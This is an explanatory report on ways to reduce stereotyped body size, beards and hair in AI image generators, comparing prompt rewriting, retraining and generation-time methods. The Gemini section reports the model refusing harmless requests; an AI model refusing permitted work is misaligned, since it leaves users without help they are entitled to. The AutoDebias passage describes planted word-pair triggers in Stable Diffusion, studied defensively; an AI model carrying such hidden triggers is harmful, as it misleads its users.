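Users can change how people look in one picture at a time by rewording their prompts. Companies that run image services can alter every prompt before it reaches the model, and developers can change the model itself or how it generates pictures. Most tests of these remedies measured gender and race, so their value for weight, beards and hair must largely be inferred.

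### Naming the feature

The simplest remedy is to ask for "a fat man", "a clean-shaven man" or "a woman with cropped hair". The evidence on whether this works is patchy and mostly old. Sobey's pictures of larger people had more errors and showed them looking less happy, and Dinkar's requests for a hooked nose failed. Newer models generally follow prompts more closely, but the evidence for this in *IMPLICIT-Bench* comes from prompts that didn't specify the stereotyped feature.

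Vaguer instructions have less effect than naming a feature. When Chakraborty and colleagues added a general instruction about fairness to their prompts, it removed only 14 to 18 percent of the differences in pose and activity that naming an occupation created between men and women. But users will name a feature only if they notice the default, and a lecturer who needs one picture of a doctor has little reason to wonder why the doctor is thin.

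### Prompt rewriting

A service can add the missing details itself. AlDahoul and colleagues placed GPT-4 between the user and Stable Diffusion XL to check whether a prompt named a profession and whether it gave a nationality, race or gender. If race or gender was missing, GPT-4 added one at random, which greatly reduced the imbalances in both.

*FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) uses a language model to list features that a picture might stereotype, with several options for each. A program then picks an option at random and adds it to the prompt, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary". Twenty people rated sets of nine pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on a scale from 1 to 5. For occupations, the average diversity rating rose from 2.79 to 3.92 when GPT-4o wrote the lists, while the rating for how well the pictures followed the prompt fell from 4.08 to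 3.79.

The method's results can only be as varied as the options the language model lists. DeepSeek-V3, the other language model in the study, listed only "male" for 21 of 131 occupations and only "female" for 14. Very few of its nurses were men. A language model that listed only "slim" and "athletic" for a dancer would pass on a weight stereotype in the same way. Sakurai and Sato published counts only for the gender, race and age options, so it is unclear whether either language model ever listed body size, beards or hair.

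Random additions can also interfere with what a user is trying to make. Popular AI describes a user whose storyboard characters changed ethnicity from one picture to the next, and random body sizes would cause the same problem. It also cites an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target pictures. Automatic rewriting of their prompts removed 58 percent of DALL-E 3's advantage over the older DALL-E 2. The experiment tested rewriting in general, not additions meant to increase diversity, but it suggests that rewriting can worsen results for people who know exactly what they want.

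Rewriting prompts also leaves the image model's associations unchanged. If a model draws fat people looking glum, adding "fat" to a third of its prompts will produce more images of fat people looking glum.

### Retraining on varied faces

Developers can change the associations themselves by training a model further on better pictures. AlDahoul and colleagues created SDXL-Div this way from Stable Diffusion XL. They took photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of 70,000 varied faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and sorted them by race with their classifier. Each caption gave the person's race and a standard description of a close-up portrait. They trained the model with low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added numbers instead of the whole network.

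Mean similarity among Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41, and among Latino faces from 0.54 to 0.39. Faces in the other groups also became more varied. The researchers didn't count beards before and after, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from more varied facial hair. The classifier may have limited the improvement. If it tends to label bearded men as Middle Eastern, the 1,551 photographs it put in that group would contain too many beards.

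A similar approach could work for body size, but it would need full-length photographs of people of many sizes in ordinary situations. Faces from Flickr would not help much, and pictures from the model itself would repeat the way it already draws fat people.

ITI-GEN, a method from 2023, leaves the network unchanged and learns from reference pictures. For each option, such as having or not having a moustache, it learns tokens, lists of numbers that work like extra words at the end of the prompt. It then generates equal numbers of pictures for every combination of options. AlDahoul and colleagues report that its developers tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 40 physical attributes, including moustaches and black hair. The CelebA face dataset also has 40 labels, including "chubby", so the tests probably included a crude measure of body size.

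Reference pictures could help with features that are hard to describe, such as a particular hair texture. But each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations, so three attributes give 8 and 40 give about 1.1 trillion. Equal numbers can also be absurd, since balancing gender and moustaches together would give half the women moustaches. AlDahoul and colleagues add that the method could not correct more complex prompts, such as "a person with green hair and eyeglasses".

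### Averaging the first steps

Developers can also change how a model generates pictures without retraining it. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the models they tested settled most of the layout in the first 10 to 25 percent of the steps. If a model follows the prompt for a man during those steps, it may place him at the stove, whereas the prompt for a woman may lead to a posed portrait. Their method, Early Attribute Marginalization, follows both prompts equally at first:

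early steps: prediction = ½ × prediction for "man" + ½ × prediction for "woman"

later steps: prediction = prediction for the user's own prompt

Averaging favours layouts that suit both prompts, so a male chef and a female chef generated from the same seed are more likely to be doing the same thing. The table shows the gaps between men and women before and after the change, using the same scores as the earlier table on hair.

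| Model | Steps averaged | Pose, gaze, activity and objects | Hair, beards and make-up | Requested gender kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 20 of 50 | 0.42 → 0.03 | 1.67 → 1.38 | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 10 of 28 | 0.61 → 0.02 | 1.93 → 1.69 | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 6 of 28 | 0.56 → 0.12 | 1.92 → 1.68 | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 8 of 20 | 0.83 → 0.14 | 1.94 → 1.87 | 100% |

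The method cut the gap in pose, gaze, activity and objects by 79 to 97 percent and needed about 1.2 times as much computing. Following only one gender in the early steps worked less well, because the requested gender appeared in only 76 to 82 percent of pictures. As a side effect, averaging made men appear at work 2 to 6 percentage points less often and changed the apparent skin tone in about half of the pairs.

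The method deliberately does not adjust hair or beards. The gap in these features still shrank by 4 to 17 percent, but a model that gave every woman long hair would mostly continue to do so.

A version for body size could average "a fat teacher" and "a thin teacher". It might give both teachers the same activity, which would help if a model tends to put fat people on couches. It would probably do less for glum faces, because expressions form later, and the gap in who smiled fell by only a third to a half. If the outline of the body forms along with the layout, a user who asked for a fat teacher might get one of average size.

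The same comparison included Fair Diffusion, an older method that steers pictures away from chosen features. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, it reduced the overall gap to 0.02, partly by reversing stereotypes. In one pair, the woman mopped the floor while the man stood idle. When Chakraborty and colleagues measured the differences regardless of direction, those that came with naming an occupation had grown to 129 percent of their original size. A correction for weight could look equally successful on average if it made lazy people thin and diligent people fat.

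### Tests on hairstyles and moustaches

Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, tested a correction directly on hair and facial hair, but they had planted the associations themselves. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 to add an unrelated feature when a prompt contained certain pairs of words. For example, a prompt containing "president" and "writing" produced a bald man. They aimed to defend models against deliberate tampering.

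In their method, a vision-language model looks at a few pictures, lists suspiciously common features and suggests alternatives, such as a ponytail in place of a mohawk. Further training rewards the image model for drawing the alternatives. The table shows how often each planted feature appeared, in percent, as counted by the vision-language models Qwen-2.5-VL, LLaMA-3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in that order. It also includes Unified Concept Editing, an older method that changes selected weights in the network.

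| Planted feature | Before | After AutoDebias | After Unified Concept Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldness | 100 / 100 / 93 | 7 / 7 / 7 | 97 / 86 / 90 |
| Moustache | 95 / 98 / 100 | 3 / 17 / 13 | 67 / 43 / 81 |
| Spiky hair | 86 / 88 / 91 | 33 / 47 / 47 | 25 / 5 / 32 |

AutoDebias removed most of the baldness and moustaches, but the older method did better on spiky hair. The three counters sometimes disagreed widely, so small differences between the methods mean little.

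The results may not carry over to ordinary stereotypes, which are usually weaker. AutoDebias acts only when a feature's share exceeds the expected share by more than 60 percentage points. DALL-E 3 made 18 percent of its lazy figures and 52 percent of its gluttonous ones fat, so AutoDebias would not act on either. If a model gave every Middle Eastern man a beard and the expected share were 60 percent, the difference would be only 40 points. The method also detects features that appear too often, so it could easily miss a group that hardly appears at all.

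Apart from the probable test of ITI-GEN on "chubby" faces, none of these methods has a published result for body size. Smith and colleagues' survey of remedies doesn't mention any such result. It is therefore unknown whether any of the methods would make fat people appear more often in images from neutral prompts, or change how a model draws them.

### Google's overcorrection

A correction that ignores context can make images inaccurate, as happened with Google's Gemini app in 2024. Google suspended the app's feature for drawing people in February, about three weeks after introducing it. MobileSyrup (2024) reports that Gemini had drawn racially diverse groups when users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and had added people who weren't white to pictures of the US Founding Fathers.

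In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range made no sense. The model had also become too cautious over time and refused harmless requests. Raghavan still defended the original aim, arguing that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity "(or any other characteristic)", but that someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" should get one.

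A careless correction for beards and hair could produce a clean-shaven Abraham Lincoln or army recruits with waist-length hair. To avoid this, a system has to account for what a prompt implies as well as what it states. AlDahoul and colleagues used GPT-4 to check whether a prompt names a country or race. That check would probably leave "a German soldier in 1943" unchanged, but it might add a random race to "a Viking shipbuilder".

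### What should the default be?

There is broad agreement that a picture should show any body size, beard or hairstyle that the user names. Raghavan holds this view about specific requests, and according to Popular AI, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) includes the same principle. People disagree about what a model should draw when the prompt doesn't specify one of these features.

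The table shows what different targets would mean for 100 pictures made from the prompt "a bus driver in Chicago", if an uncorrected model would draw fat drivers 3.4 percent of the time, the rate Warren and colleagues found for DALL-E 3.

| Target | Fat drivers |
|---|---|
| Match adults in the United States | 73 |
| Match the general population in the patient audit | 32 |
| Equal shares of fat people and others | 50 |
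| Equal shares of thin, average and fat people | 33 |
| Follow the prompt and add nothing | 3 |
| Let users' choices decide (invented preferences) | 2 to 5 |

**Matching a population.** According to Popular AI, OpenAI announced in 2022 that DALL-E 2's results would reflect the diversity of the world's population when prompts left race or gender open. The main advantage of this approach is that the pictures would not mislead viewers about how common different kinds of people are. But someone has to choose the population, and in the table that choice alone changes the number from 32 to 73.

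Sakurai and Sato, whose method can match employment statistics, raise the more serious objection that such statistics partly reflect discrimination and unequal access to education. This also applies to weight, because stigma affects job interviews. If employers avoid hiring fat receptionists, a model that matched the statistics would reproduce their prejudice.

**Equal shares.** AlDahoul and colleagues call equal representation perhaps the most intuitive target, though their method can aim for others. Equal representation gives small groups more visibility and doesn't require population statistics. OpenAI also used it. Popular AI reports that Conitzer and Leben described instructions from December 2023 that told ChatGPT to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability" in its image descriptions. The rule was gone a month later.

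The same instructions mentioned bodies and hair, but not to vary them. When a user named a public figure, ChatGPT had to describe someone of similar gender and physique who didn't look like that person. When a user asked for a copyrighted character, it had to describe a different character, for instance one with another hairstyle.

Giving each category an equal share of images works badly for body size and hair length because neither has natural categories. If people are split into fat and not fat, 50 of 100 drivers would be fat, but adding a category for thin people would reduce that to 33. If "thin" means underweight, a third of the drivers would be underweight, compared with 5 percent of the general population.

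Sakurai and Sato offer a compromise between the two targets, with a setting called the temperature, T:

adjusted share = (population share)^(1/T) ÷ sum of the same quantity over all groups

When T is 1, the result matches the population. As T grows, the groups approach equal shares. In the patient audit's population, 5 percent of people are underweight, 63 percent normal weight and 32 percent overweight. Setting T to 2 changes these shares to about 14, 50 and 36 percent. Using T makes the compromise between matching the population and equal shares explicit, but someone still has to choose its value and the categories.

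**One option is to follow the user's words and add nothing.** Popular AI argues that diversity goals become a product defect when they override the context that makes a picture useful. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, similarly argues for user freedom in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). The Decoder quotes Jang as saying that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Jang was writing about what users may ask for, not about defaults, but the argument also counts against rewriting their requests.

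This approach respects people who have chosen their words carefully. But it leaves the driver's size to the training data and earlier tuning, which in this example produce 3 fat drivers in 100, a result the user didn't ask for either.

**Leaving it to the market.** Few people openly argue for this. The Decoder comes closest to describing it, noting that looser restrictions at competitors such as xAI may push OpenAI to keep pace. One argument in its favour is that a company may lose users if they dislike the people its model draws. Another is that different services can suit different tastes. Tuning a model on users' preferences already works somewhat like a market.

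However, users can choose only among the pictures a model offers them. Suppose 60 percent prefer the thinner of two drivers, and tuning multiplies the odds of a fat driver by 40 ÷ 60. The share of fat drivers would fall from 3.4 to about 2.3 percent. If 60 percent preferred the fatter driver instead, the share would rise only to about 5 percent, and reaching 73 percent would take eleven rounds of tuning. The pictures also affect people who have no say in the choice, such as a teenager who sees thin figures in a feed or a fat person who never appears in one.

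Of the four, matching a relevant population seems the best starting point for the bus driver, because it doesn't require dividing a continuous feature into arbitrary categories or leave the result to old training data. It is less suitable for jobs where hiring discrimination affects the figures. It also won't work without reliable figures, which may often be missing for beards and hairstyles.

Any target also needs a margin of error. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers who claim to have made a model fair should state in advance how far its output may be from the target. Estimating a share near 32 percent to within 5 points takes about 335 pictures, so a few good examples can't show that a model has reached its target.

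The choice of population matters much less for stereotypes about character. Whatever share of drivers should be fat, there is no good reason for it to be higher for "a lazy bus driver" than for "a diligent bus driver". A developer can aim to remove that difference without deciding how many fat people a neutral prompt should produce. Developers can also aim to make fat drivers smile as often as thin ones, and to vary the style of men's beards without deciding how many men should have one.
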